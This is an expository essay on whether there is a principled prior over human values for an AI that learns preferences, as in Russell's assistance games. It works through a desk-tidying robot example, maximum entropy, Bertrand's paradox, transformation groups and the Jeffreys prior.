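# Is There a Principled Prior over Human Values for an AI That Is Uncertain About Them?

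## How a machine can be uncertain about what people want

A prior over human values is a probability distribution over the things a person might want, which an AI system starts from before it has observed that person. In one line of research, designers give a machine the task of serving someone's preferences instead of a fixed objective, and the machine infers those preferences from what the person does. It needs a prior to begin this inference. The question is whether some priors are correct, or whether every prior is a choice that somebody must take responsibility for. Statisticians and philosophers have long argued about the same question for priors in general.

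Much of this research goes back to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes the usual way of building AI as a "standard model": people define an objective and the machine pursues it. That works for chess. Outside games, people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue a wrong objective just as hard as a right one. Russell's alternative rests on three principles from the book *Human Compatible* (2019), which the AI researcher Rohin Shah summarised for the Alignment Newsletter:

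1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The principle of initial uncertainty does not specify a prior. A machine satisfies it whether it spreads its belief evenly over a thousand hypotheses or puts 99% on one of them. According to Shah, Russell adds that the machine should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero, which excludes some priors but leaves infinitely many. Russell lists how to formulate the machine's initial uncertainty among the key open questions for every branch of AI that gives up the fixed objective.

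### Utility, reward and Alice's desk

Before anyone can put probabilities on wants, they need a way to write wants down. The standard tool is the utility function, a numerical scale that represents someone's preferences over outcomes and gambles. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency acts as if maximising the expected value of such a scale. (One of the rules is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.)

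A person's choices between gambles determine the relative sizes of their utilities. Suppose someone likes coffee better than tea and tea better than water, and is indifferent between a guaranteed cup of tea and a coin toss between coffee and water. If coffee has a utility of 1 and water 0, then tea has 0.5. The numbers 30, 20 and 10 would represent the same preferences, as would any other positive rescaling or shift. Machine learning mostly uses reward functions, which express utility as a score for each state or action. The machine adds up the scores over time, usually giving later ones less weight.

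Now take a household robot that could tidy Alice's desk. Tidying gains 1 unit of neatness and loses 2 units of undisturbed papers, since Alice's piles have an order of their own. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight Alice puts on neatness, and 1 − w the weight she puts on undisturbed papers. Tidying is then worth

w × 1 − (1 − w) × 2 = 3w − 2,

against 0 for leaving the desk alone. It is right when w exceeds 2/3 and wrong when w falls below. The robot knows everything in this story except w.

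If the robot has to act at once, with no chance to learn more, only the average of its distribution over w matters, because the value of tidying is linear in w. A prior that treats every w from 0 to 1 as equally likely has an average of 1/2, which makes tidying worth −0.5 in expectation, so the robot leaves the desk as it is. A prior with an average of 0.7 makes tidying worth +0.1, so the robot tidies.

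### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined this kind of situation as a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, which most researchers now call an "assistance game". It has two players, a person and a robot, and the following parts.

| Part | What it is | At Alice's desk |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | desk tidy, desk untidy |
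| Aᴴ | the actions open to the person | tidy, leave it |
| Aᴿ | the actions open to the robot | tidy, leave it |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | tidying makes the desk tidy |
| Θ | the possible values of a hidden preference parameter θ, which only the person observes | every w from 0 to 1 |
| R | the shared reward: a number for each state, pair of actions and value of θ | 3w − 2 for tidying, 0 for leaving |
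| P₀ | the initial distribution over the starting state and θ | an untidy desk, and a prior over w |
| γ | a discount factor between 0 and 1 | how much tomorrow's reward counts today |

The game begins with a random draw from P₀, which sets the starting state and the value of θ. Only the person sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. In some later versions, such as the one in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the person moves first and the robot responds.

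P₀ contains the prior, which is both the robot's initial belief about θ and the distribution over which the game takes the expectation when it ranks strategies. A strategy that is optimal in an assistance game is therefore optimal relative to P₀ and may be poor relative to another distribution. Within the model, θ is drawn from P₀, so the robot's initial belief is correct by construction. In reality, nobody draws Alice's preferences from a known distribution, so a designer who builds a robot on this template has to choose P₀, and the mathematics of the game doesn't help with that choice.

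Once play starts, the robot's belief about θ summarizes everything it has learned about the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and that belief, so we next need to specify how the belief changes.

### Learning from what Alice does

Bayes' rule gives the change. When the robot sees an action a, the new probability of each hypothesis is

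P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) × P(θ′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses θ′. P(θ) is the prior and P(θ | a) the posterior. P(a | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with preferences θ would do a. The denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The likelihood requires a model of how people choose. Perfect rationality is too strict a model: as Russell points out, a machine that assumed it would watch someone lose a game of chess and conclude that the player had wanted to lose. The usual substitute is noisy rationality, on which people choose better options more often than worse ones and make fewer errors when more is at stake. In the form that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give,

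P(a | θ) = exp(β × Q(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′; θ)),

where Q(a; θ) is the value of action a to someone with preferences θ, the sum runs over the available actions a′, and β sets how reliable the person is. As β approaches zero the person picks at random. As β grows without limit the person always picks one of the best options.

Suppose the robot considers just two hypotheses about Alice. Either w = 0.8, and tidying is worth 0.4, or w = 0.4, and tidying is worth −0.8. It gives each a probability of one half, so tidying has an expected value of −0.2 and the robot would leave the desk. On Monday it watches Alice face the same choice, and she tidies. With β = 2, an Alice with w = 0.8 tidies with probability e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + 1), about 0.69. An Alice with w = 0.4 tidies with probability e^−1.6 / (e^−1.6 + 1), about 0.17. Bayes' rule then gives

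P(w = 0.8 | she tidied) = (0.69 × 0.5) / (0.69 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.5) ≈ 0.80.

The expected value of tidying climbs to a little over 0.16. On Tuesday, with the desk untidy again and Alice out, the robot tidies.

A second robot, identical except that it began with a probability of 0.2 on w = 0.8, watches the same act, applies the same rule, and arrives at about 0.51. Tidying still has a negative expected value (about −0.19), so this robot leaves the desk alone, though neither robot has made a mistake in its reasoning.

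How the robot models Alice's choices also matters. If β is 1 instead of 2, Alice's act is weaker evidence, and the robot that started at one half reaches only 0.66, just short of the 2/3 it needs for tidying to be worthwhile. An act that is equally likely under every hypothesis leaves the prior unchanged.

### Where researchers have found their priors

In practice, researchers have chosen whatever prior P₀ suited the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate their game with a robot that makes office supplies. The person's parameter θ is the relative value of paperclips against staples, and the prior is uniform from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, then after seeing two staples the robot has a posterior that is uniform between 0 and 1/3. Its best move is to act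 as though θ were 1/6 and make 90 staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't justify the uniform prior, and such a small example hardly needs a justification, but the prior can still change what the robot does. If the person makes one of each, which in the example means that θ lies between 1/3 and 2/3, a robot with a uniform prior makes 50 of each, while a robot with a prior concentrated near θ = 0.6 would make 90 paperclips.

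In larger problems, the designer has to choose a prior that favors some goals over others. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a world like that of the video game Minecraft. Here θ is the finished house and can take more than 10^400 values, whereas earlier assistance games mostly used about ten. The prior in *AssistanceZero* is a dataset of houses, from which each round of training draws its goal. Under a uniform prior over all arrangements of blocks, seeing one block would not have helped the assistant predict where the next should go. With the dataset as its prior, the assistant could see a few blocks and guess at a roof. On houses not in its training data, it cut the number of blocks a simulated builder had to place or break from 200 to 158, and more of each house was finished. This is good evidence for the prior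 if future users want houses like those in the dataset.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell said on the AI-safety podcast AXRP that the right prior depends on its use. He would fit it to data for a product with a large user base, but for a worst-case analysis he would want as broad a set of possible utility functions as he could get. He added that much of the analysis of assistance games was missing a more rigorous way of developing priors.

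### What could make a prior principled

The search for a rigorous way to choose a prior has a long history outside AI. Most Bayesians agree that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and should change by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in. They divide into camps over what further rules, if any, the prior should follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this the problem of the priors.

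Subjective Bayesians, among them Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, permit any prior that is coherent, which roughly means that its probabilities are consistent with one another. In their view, a prior expresses a judgement, and two people with the same information may judge differently. Critics commonly object that this permits too much. A robot could coherently hold that what Alice does on Monday has no bearing on what she wants on Tuesday, and it would then never learn what she wants from what she does. Some subjectivists reply that, under suitable conditions, people who start with different priors will eventually come to agree if they see the same evidence. Others compare probability to logic, which can be used to check whether premises are consistent but not to choose them.

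Objective Bayesians, such as Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes, hold that a given state of information fixes one correct prior, at least in many cases, because a prior should be not only coherent but also free of bias and of opinions stronger than the information warrants. Suppose one knows only that a die has six symmetrical faces. A subjective Bayesian says that one *may* give each face a probability of 1/6, and an objective Bayesian says that one *ought* to. Maximum entropy, the rule of choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known, extends this reasoning to cases where one has some information already. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Jaynes and several other prominent objectivists are not committed to a single permissible state of belief for every body of evidence.

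Some statisticians would drop the labels "subjective" and "objective" altogether. In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, Gelman and Hennig (2015) find them mostly unhelpful and would rather ask whether a method is transparent and impartial, whether it corresponds to observable reality, and whether it acknowledges several perspectives and its own context. A prior can openly be a judgement and still have most of these virtues, since they are compatible with one another. But they don't settle whether two careful design teams could disagree about Alice without one of them being wrong. To answer that, it helps to separate three things that "principled" might mean.

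The most demanding claim is that the information alone determines the prior. This is an instance of what *Impermissive Bayesianism* calls Evidential Uniqueness, the thesis that a person's evidence alone determines what the person should believe. If that holds for human values, two teams that know the same things about people must give their robots the same prior over w, regardless of convenience, taste or caution.

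Another possible meaning is independence from description. One designer may describe Alice by w, while a colleague may describe the same preference by the rate at which she would trade undisturbed papers for neatness, which is w / (1 − w), so that tidying is right when the rate exceeds 2. Anyone can pick a distribution over w and translate it into a distribution over the rate, so the requirement applies to the rule that produces the prior. The rule should give the same probability that Alice wants her desk tidied whichever description it is applied to.

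One could also justify a prior by its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "forward-looking" Bayesians, who first decide what beliefs should look like after various possible courses of evidence and then choose priors that would lead to those beliefs. They might require, for example, that whichever hypothesis under consideration is true, its probability eventually becomes high and stays high. Many different priors can meet such a requirement, so it will seldom single one out. For a robot, the natural results to judge are its actions, such as how often it tidies a desk whose owner wanted it left alone. But that frequency is an average over possible owners, and calculating it requires a distribution over what owners want. A designer who considers only the worst case doesn't need that distribution, but still has to decide which owners are possible.

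## Spreading belief evenly: indifference and maximum entropy

One objective Bayesian answer is that a prior should contain no information that its holder lacks. A robot that has never met Alice does not know whether she cares more about neatness or about her piles. If its prior favors neatness anyway, the robot may sort her desk because of an assumption that nobody had evidence for. Jaynes (1968) argued in *Prior Probabilities* that consistency requires two people with the same relevant information to assign the same prior probabilities. He granted that a prior is "subjective" in the sense that it describes a state of knowledge, which no experiment can measure. But he thought it should not depend on the personality of whoever holds it, and he said that Savage's more permissive view belonged to psychology.

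This is appealing for a machine that will serve people its designers have never met. A rule that turned stated information into a single prior would keep out the designers' opinions about how others ought to live, or at least expose them, since a critic could ask which piece of information justified each departure from an even spread. An even spread also makes it easier for Alice to change the robot's beliefs, whereas a prior with 99% on one hypothesis takes a lot of evidence to overturn.

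### From indifference to entropy

The oldest rule of this kind is the principle of indifference. If exactly one of n possibilities is true and nothing you know favors any of them over the others, each gets a probability of 1/n. The symmetry argument for it is that swapping the labels on the possibilities doesn't change your information, so it shouldn't change your probabilities.

The principle of indifference no longer applies once you have information that favors some possibilities over others. Suppose the robot considers three values of w, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and its designers have good reason to set the expected value of w at 0.6. Equal probabilities would give 0.5, so they don't fit, but infinitely many other distributions do. For example, probabilities of 0, 2/3 and 1/3 fit, and so do 1/3, 0 and 2/3, but each rules out a value that the designers had no reason to rule out.

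Maximum entropy is a way of choosing among them. The entropy of a distribution is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The entropy of a probability distribution is zero when one possibility has all the probability, and highest, at log n, when all n possibilities are equally probable. Jaynes's rule is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit what you know. If you know only the list of possibilities, the rule gives each the same probability, as the principle of indifference does.

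If you know the average of some quantity f, the rule leads to an exponential. The probabilities must satisfy Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢ fᵢ = F, where F is the known average. To maximize H under these two conditions, attach a multiplier to each (α and λ) and set the derivative with respect to every pᵢ to zero:

−log pᵢ − 1 − α + λfᵢ = 0.

So log pᵢ is a constant plus λfᵢ, which means that

pᵢ = exp(λfᵢ) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(λfⱼ).

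Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and λ takes the value that makes the average equal F. The maximum entropy distribution is unique because entropy is strictly concave. Each further known average adds a term to the exponent.

For the robot, f is w. A λ of about 1.74 gives the three hypotheses probabilities of 0.181, 0.305 and 0.514. The entropy of this distribution is 1.01, against 0.64 for either of the lopsided distributions above. All three distributions have the same average, so a robot that starts with any of them values tidying at −0.2. But if Alice then tidies once (with β = 2, as before), the maximum-entropy robot comes to value tidying at 0.19, while a robot that started with 0, 2/3 and 1/3 comes to value it at barely above zero.

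Why entropy, and not some other measure of spread? Jaynes's main argument is a count. Imagine repeating an experiment M times. Many different sequences of results produce the same frequencies, and as M grows, the logarithm of their number, divided by M, approaches the entropy of those frequencies. The maximum-entropy distribution is therefore the set of frequencies that can come about in the most ways, given the constraints, and its lead over any rival grows exponentially with M. (Other statisticians defend the rule as a hedge against the worst case, which is an argument about losses more than about information.)

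Jaynes accepted that experiments can contradict the rule's predictions. He imagined a Mr. A who knows two averages and a Mr. B who knows a third as well. They will usually predict different frequencies, and the experiment may contradict both if a constraint that neither knows about is at work. He thought such failures were useful because they can reveal a missing constraint. Around 1900 the physicist Willard Gibbs was, in effect, maximizing entropy under the laws of classical mechanics, and his predictions of heat capacities were wrong because those laws left out the constraint that energy comes in discrete levels.

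The rule also needs information that is testable, which Jaynes defined to mean that, for any proposed distribution, one can determine whether the distribution agrees with it. "The expected value of w is 0.6" is testable. His example of information that is not testable is the report that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might be greater than 100. The report may well be relevant, but nobody knows how to turn it into a constraint. Much of what designers know about human wants, such as the fact that Alice winces when someone straightens a pile, is more like the report about Jones.

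The rule still has defenders, including the philosopher Williamson (2024), who presents it in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* as a way to stay as non-committal as possible about whatever the evidence leaves open. He also generalizes it to logical languages in which there may be no unique distribution with the greatest entropy, so the same information can lead to different priors.

### Maximum entropy over behavior

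A popular method for learning rewards also has "maximum entropy" in its name and is easily mistaken for a source of priors. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008 and tried it on the recorded routes of taxi drivers. They described each route by features, such as the kinds of road it used, and required the predicted routes to match the average features of the observed ones. Many distributions over routes meet this requirement, and they chose the one with the greatest entropy. By the derivation above, a route's probability is then proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. The weights serve as the reward function.

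The method spreads probability over people's actions, given a reward function. Suppose Alice tidies on 70% of days. With β = 2, a weight of w ≈ 0.81 reproduces this figure, and the method returns only that best-fitting value. It supplies the likelihood, P(a | θ), in much the same noisily rational form that assistance games use. A designer still has to get the prior, P(θ), and with it the initial probability of w = 0.81, from somewhere else.

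### Two even priors for one desk

Maximum entropy has more trouble with independence from description, the requirement that a rule give the same answer however one describes Alice's preferences. Let w now take any value from 0 to 10/11, so that her exchange rate r = w/(1 − w) runs from 0 to 10. Every value of r corresponds to exactly one value of w. Suppose one designer spreads belief evenly over w and another spreads it evenly over r.

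The average of w is 5/11 under the first prior. Under the second, it is the average of r/(1 + r) for r between 0 and 10, which is 1 − (ln 11)/10, or about 0.76. Both designers score tidying as 3w − 2.

| Prior | Average w | Probability that tidying is right | Expected value of tidying | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over w | 0.45 | 27% | −0.64 | leaves the desk |
| Even over r | 0.76 | 80% | +0.28 | tidies |

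Both designers know the same things about Alice, and both descriptions are ordinary. Economists often work with exchange rates of this sort, and machine-learning researchers often work with weights. A third designer might prefer the inverse rate, 1/r. Because r can be arbitrarily close to zero, 1/r has no upper limit, and no even distribution exists over an infinite range.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed a version of this problem in 1889. He asked how likely it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. If one end of the chord is fixed and the other is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, the answer is 1/3. If the chord's distance from the center is spread evenly along a radius, the answer is 1/2. If its midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the disc, the answer is 1/4. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's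 version is closer to Alice's case. A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimeters. How likely is it that the next cube has an edge of at most 1 centimeter? The answer is 1/2 if we spread belief evenly over edge length, 1/4 if we spread it over the area of a face, and 1/8 if we spread it over volume. Length, area and volume are different descriptions of the same unknown, just as w and r are.

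Maximum entropy doesn't escape this. For a continuous quantity x, the obvious formula, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, changes its value when one changes variables. Jaynes replaced it with

H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)] dx,

where m is a reference measure, the baseline for what counts as evenly spread. This quantity stays the same under a change of variables, provided that one translates p and m together. But if you know only the range of x, the distribution that maximizes it is m itself, rescaled to add up to one. So the designer who chooses m has already chosen the prior for the case of ignorance. In terms of w, a measure that is even over r is proportional to 1/(1 − w)², which is 121 times as high at the top of the range as at the bottom. Most people would not call that even, but it is exactly as even over r as the other measure is over w.

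Jaynes acknowledged that the conclusions depend on the measure, and that maximum entropy could not be a full solution until someone had resolved this. He hoped that symmetries would supply the measure, an idea somewhat related to the Jeffreys prior. More information can remove some of the disagreement between the two designers. If both learned that the expected value of w was 0.6, they would agree to leave the desk alone today, but they would still learn from Alice at different rates.

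Even with a finite list of hypotheses, an even spread depends on how someone drew up the list. If the options are "leave the desk" and "tidy it", tidying gets 1/2. If they are "leave it", "sort the papers by date" and "sort them by subject", tidying gets 2/3. Jaynes thought maximum entropy might be the final answer for discrete priors, and reported that in several years of routine use in physics and engineering it had never failed to give a reasonable result. But physical theory often specifies the possible states of a system, and there is no comparable theory of what humans might want.

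### Present moral beliefs as the reference

One could also give up on a neutral measure and start from the beliefs people already have. The AI researcher Beren Millidge did this in August 2026, in a proposal called "Maximum Entropy Morality". Millidge wants an AI to hold a wide distribution over moral views and revise it as moral understanding develops, rather than simply obey some person or institution or hold a fixed and final conception of the good.

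It would do so within constraints. The AI should avoid closing off options irreversibly, and it should record every change to its values so that people can contest or undo it. No single agent should be able to dominate the rest. Individuals should have room to live by values that the system as a whole does not share. Existing people and other beings that matter morally should keep basic rights, and humans should keep a real part in working out what is right. Millidge acknowledges that these constraints have moral content of their own, but hopes that people with very different moral views can accept them more easily than they could a complete account of the good.

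Inside the constraints, entropy governs how beliefs change, and the AI does not treat it as something good in itself. "Moral data" might include the preferences people express, signs of suffering, or a new philosophical argument. When such data arrive, the AI moves to the distribution p that fits them while minimizing the relative entropy

D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log (pᵢ / qᵢ),

where q is the reference distribution. Millidge suggests our present moral beliefs as probably a good choice for q. If the new data fix the average of some quantity f, the result is pᵢ = qᵢ exp(λfᵢ) / Z, the earlier exponential with q in front. The physicist Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, gives the general case for updating in this way. What people have laboriously learned should stay in place unless new information makes it obsolete, so beliefs should move only as far as the information requires. On Caticha's account,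 Bayes' rule and Jaynes's original method are both special cases.

Choosing q does settle the disagreement between the two designers. If both start from the same beliefs about Alice, they can translate those beliefs between w and r and will always agree. But then the prior is simply q, and the updating rule doesn't help choose it. Until some moral data arrive, minimizing relative entropy returns q unchanged, however narrow or prejudiced it is. If q gives a moral view zero probability, no later data can raise it. Millidge thinks present moral uncertainty is deep enough that q should have very high entropy, but defining that entropy requires its own choice of measure, and the prior also depends heavily on whose beliefs count as "ours".

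Millidge recognizes that many nearly identical moral theories could together sway the AI's decisions, so the proposal would give less weight to theories that resemble one another. But this requires a measure of similarity between moral theories, and choosing one raises the same problem as choosing whether to sort by date or by subject. Millidge deliberately leaves the space of theories vague and expects a real AI to follow the scheme only approximately. The proposal gives much more guidance on how to revise moral beliefs cautiously than on where they should start.

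### The conflict with Bayes' rule

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony also questioned, in 1971, whether maximum entropy is compatible with ordinary Bayesian learning. The robot with three hypotheses illustrates their argument. With no information, maximum entropy gives w = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 a probability of 1/3 each. Now suppose the robot is about to learn the expected value of w. If that value is 0.4 or 0.6, maximum entropy lowers the probability of the middle hypothesis to 0.305. The probability falls for every value except 0.5.

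A Bayesian cannot expect that, because under Bayes' rule today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. If every possible piece of news would lower the probability of the middle hypothesis or leave it unchanged, then 1/3 is already too high, unless the robot, which claimed to start from ignorance, is certain in advance that the figure will be 0.5. Friedman and Shimony's example was a physical system with known energy states. In *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, Friedman (1973) restates their conclusion that Jaynes's rule is consistent in this case only if one is sure beforehand that the system's surroundings are infinitely hot.

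Myron Tribus and Hector Motroni, two of Jaynes's defenders, replied that "the expected value is the midpoint" and "I have no reason to prefer any value" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman answered that they mean the same thing only to someone who already accepts Jaynes's rule. The first requires information that fixes the average, which someone making the second statement doesn't have.

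Art Hobson argued that this certainty was reasonable. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, tested his argument on a die about which we know only that it is a cube with the usual spots. On Hobson's account, we should be certain that the long-run average of its tosses will be 3.5. But the average would differ if the die's center of mass were closer to some faces than to others, and nothing we know rules that out. Being certain of 3.5 therefore means giving probability zero to most of the places where the center of mass could be, which is odd for a method meant to acknowledge ignorance.

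Shimony's further worry matters for a robot that has to learn. When Hobson applied maximum entropy to whole sequences of tosses, the tosses came out independent. Jaynes regarded this as a virtue, because with no information about correlations, one should not assume any. Suppose the robot applies the same method to whether Alice wants her desk tidied on Monday and on Tuesday. There are four combinations, each with a probability of 1/4. If the robot then finds out that she wanted it tidied on Monday, its probability for Tuesday is still 1/2, and it would be 1/2 even after a thousand such Mondays. Critics of subjective Bayesianism complain that a robot can be coherent and still never learn, but here the objective rule has produced such a robot. Jaynes could fairly reply that the designers left out something they know, that both days concern the same woman, and he always held users responsible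 for including everything relevant. They can include it by treating w as a lasting trait, but then they need a prior over w.

Caticha offers what seems the best reply to Friedman and Shimony. He distinguishes knowing nothing from knowing that a particular average is relevant without knowing its value. In the first case, one should keep the even distribution. In the second, one should work out the maximum-entropy distribution for each possible value and average these distributions, which does lower the probability of the middle hypothesis. The probabilities can differ without contradiction because the information differs. He supports this with the example of a three-sided die. If one relabels the faces and treats the average of the new labels as the relevant quantity, a different face loses probability, so the choice of quantity must carry information.

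This removes the contradiction, but it depends heavily on knowing which quantities are relevant. Caticha says one has to settle that case by case. He accepts that such judgments are inevitably subjective, though success or failure in practice can still show them to be right or wrong. A physicist can check a prediction against a thermometer, but nobody yet has the results for a new AI with a new user. Designers must also choose how to turn data into constraints. Uffink (1996) was not satisfied by Jaynes's argument for the usual practice, which is to set expected values equal to observed averages, and showed that other ways of constructing constraints lead to very different probabilities. Even under the usual practice, a survey that yields an average for w also yields one for r, and the designers must decide which to impose.

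Relative entropy has a similar problem. Teddy Seidenfeld's *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986) showed that maximum entropy depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and extended Friedman and Shimony's objection to cover relative-entropy updates on new odds. An earlier puzzle of this type, by van Fraassen, can be adapted to Alice. Suppose the robot assigns probability 1/2 to her caring mostly about her papers, 1/4 to her wanting neatness for its own sake, and 1/4 to her wanting it for visitors. It then learns that if she wants neatness, the odds are 3 to 1 that visitors are the reason. Minimizing relative entropy lowers the probability that she wants neatness at all from 0.50 to 0.47. Odds of 3 to 1 the other way would lower it by the same amount. Under Millidge's update rule, an argument about which version of utilitarianism is best if utilitarianism is true could lower the probability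 of utilitarianism, whichever version it favored.

*Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism* (Williamson 2009) accepts that maximum entropy and Bayes' rule conflict, and argues that the conflict counts against Bayes' rule as a way of updating. Jon Williamson's later book gives the example of a Scandinavian named Peterson. You learn that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes. Maximum entropy gives a probability of 0.8 that Peterson is a Swede, which seems right, but someone with coherent though peculiar starting beliefs could reach 0.5 by Bayes' rule. The example does less damage to Bayes' rule than it appears to, because a person who reached 0.5 would seem to know, or think they know, something else about Peterson, and moving to 0.8 would ignore that information. A reviewer for the Mathematical Association of America called the argument ingenious but equally controversial,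 and the matter far from settled.

Most designers of assistance games would not want to give up Bayes' rule, because their robots use it to learn. They can still use maximum entropy once, to set the prior, and then update it with Bayes' rule. In a 1968 example, Jaynes used maximum entropy to assign probabilities to the position of an impurity atom in a crystal, given a known average, and then used Bayes' theorem to update them on the results of firing neutrons at it. This works when the averages come before the observations. If a new study of what people want from their desks comes out after the robot has gone into service, its designers must decide whether to treat the study as a constraint or as evidence, and their choice may change how the robot treats Alice's desk.

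## Using symmetry to fix the prior

Jaynes used symmetry to find the reference measure that maximum entropy requires. His method of transformation groups applies his rule that the same information should lead to the same prior to a problem that can be described in two ways. If changing the description turns the problem into an equivalent one, the prior should have the same form before and after the change, a condition that sometimes only one prior meets.

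In one of his examples, two observers estimate how often some event happens, using clocks that run at different speeds. Where the first finds a rate of λ, the second finds qλ. Let f be the first observer's prior density and g the second's. They are describing the same event, so f(λ) = q g(qλ). Neither knows anything about the time scale, so Jaynes says they are in the same state of knowledge and must use the same function. Then

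f(λ) = q f(qλ) for every q,

and the only solution is f(λ) ∝ 1/λ. This prior gives every doubling the same weight, so the range from 1 to 2 counts for as much as the range from 100 to 200. By similar reasoning, a quantity with no natural zero gets a flat prior.

### Tossing straws at Bertrand's circle

The best-known use of the method is on Bertrand's question about random chords, which has the rival answers 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, pointed out that Bertrand never said how large the circle was, where it lay, or which way the observer faced, so if the question has an answer, it can't depend on any of these.

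He described a chord by its midpoint, at distance r from the center of a circle of radius R. Because the observer's direction doesn't matter, the density of midpoints depends only on r. Because size doesn't matter, a smaller circle inside the first must show the same pattern, which restricts the density to the form

f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q)

for some positive q. This rules out the answer 1/3, while q = 1 gives 1/2 and q = 2 gives 1/4. For position, Jaynes imagined a long straw lying across two overlapping circles. It cuts a chord in each, and the two midpoints must have matching probabilities. Only q = 1 allows that, so the answer is 1/2. He and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and 128 hits fitted the prediction very well.

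Critics reply that Jaynes's answer depends heavily on his choice to throw straws. Shackel argues in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that Jaynes solved a narrower problem, about chords that long straight lines cut from circles. Nothing in Bertrand's question requires a chord in one circle to line up with a chord in another. Drory (2015) goes further in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* and derives all three answers from the same symmetries. Suppose one throws darts to mark the midpoints of chords. If the circle moves, the midpoint stays where it is and the chord changes, so requiring that position not matter now gives 1/4. Suppose instead that one spins a needle at the center, walks to the edge in the direction it points, and spins again to choose the direction of the chord. Then the answer is 1/3.

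Drory's objection seems right, and it matters more for preferences than for chords. A physicist can often say what process produced a set of chords. To use a symmetry of Alice's preferences in the same way, a designer would have to say how people form their preferences, which is a large part of what the designer doesn't know.

A problem can also have too many symmetries for any prior to respect them all. Jaynes admitted that he could not apply his method to an old puzzle about a mixture of water and wine in unknown proportions. The puzzle resembles the choice between the weight w and the exchange rate r, and he suspected that it left too much unspecified for any prior to respect every symmetry. Norton (2006), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, proves a result of this kind for a quantity known only to lie between 0 and 1.

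Let that quantity be w. We could just as well describe Alice by 1 − w, so the probability that w is below 0.2 should equal the probability that it is above 0.8. We could also describe her by 1 − √(2w − w²), which also runs from 1 down to 0 and gives back w when applied twice. It maps 0.2 to 0.4, so the probability that w is below 0.2 should also equal the probability that it is above 0.4. That leaves no probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Repeating the argument from other starting points removes the probability everywhere. Rejecting 1 − √(2w − w²) because nobody would describe Alice that way requires a judgement about which descriptions are natural. Norton concludes that complete ignorance isn't a probability distribution. He also doubts the example with the clocks, since both observers know how their units are related and so are not in quite the same position.

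### The Jeffreys prior for a noisy choice

Harold Jeffreys found another way to keep a prior from depending on how the parameters are described, by deriving it from the model of the data. The problem had arisen in the nineteenth century, when statisticians described the spread of a normal distribution in four different ways, and a flat prior on each led to a different posterior for the mean (Berger, 2025).

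Jeffreys's general rule, from 1946, makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. The Fisher information is the expected square of the derivative of the log-likelihood, and it measures how well one observation can be expected to distinguish a value of the unknown from nearby values. Replacing t with another description s multiplies the information by (dt/ds)², and therefore multiplies its square root by |dt/ds|. A probability density changes by the same factor, so the rule gives the same prior whichever description one starts from.

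Take a noisily rational Alice who chooses between tidying and leaving the desk. Let t be the utility of tidying minus the utility of leaving, in units that make β equal to 1. She tidies with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

If she tidies, the log-likelihood is log p, and its derivative with respect to t is 1 − p. If she leaves the desk, the derivative is −p. The Fisher information is therefore

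I(t) = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Its square root equals 1/(2 cosh(t/2)), and the area under that curve is π, so the Jeffreys prior is

f(t) = 1 / (2π cosh(t/2)).

In terms of p, this is 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. It is highest near 0 and 1, and gives a 41% probability that Alice tidies less than a tenth or more than nine-tenths of the time. In terms of t, it is highest at zero and falls away on both sides, because the rule gives little probability to ranges of t where different values are hard to distinguish by watching her. If t = 0 she tidies half the time, and if t = 2 she tidies 88% of the time, so a few days of watching would help to tell these apart. If t is 6 or 8 she almost always tidies, and the robot could watch for months without learning which value was true.

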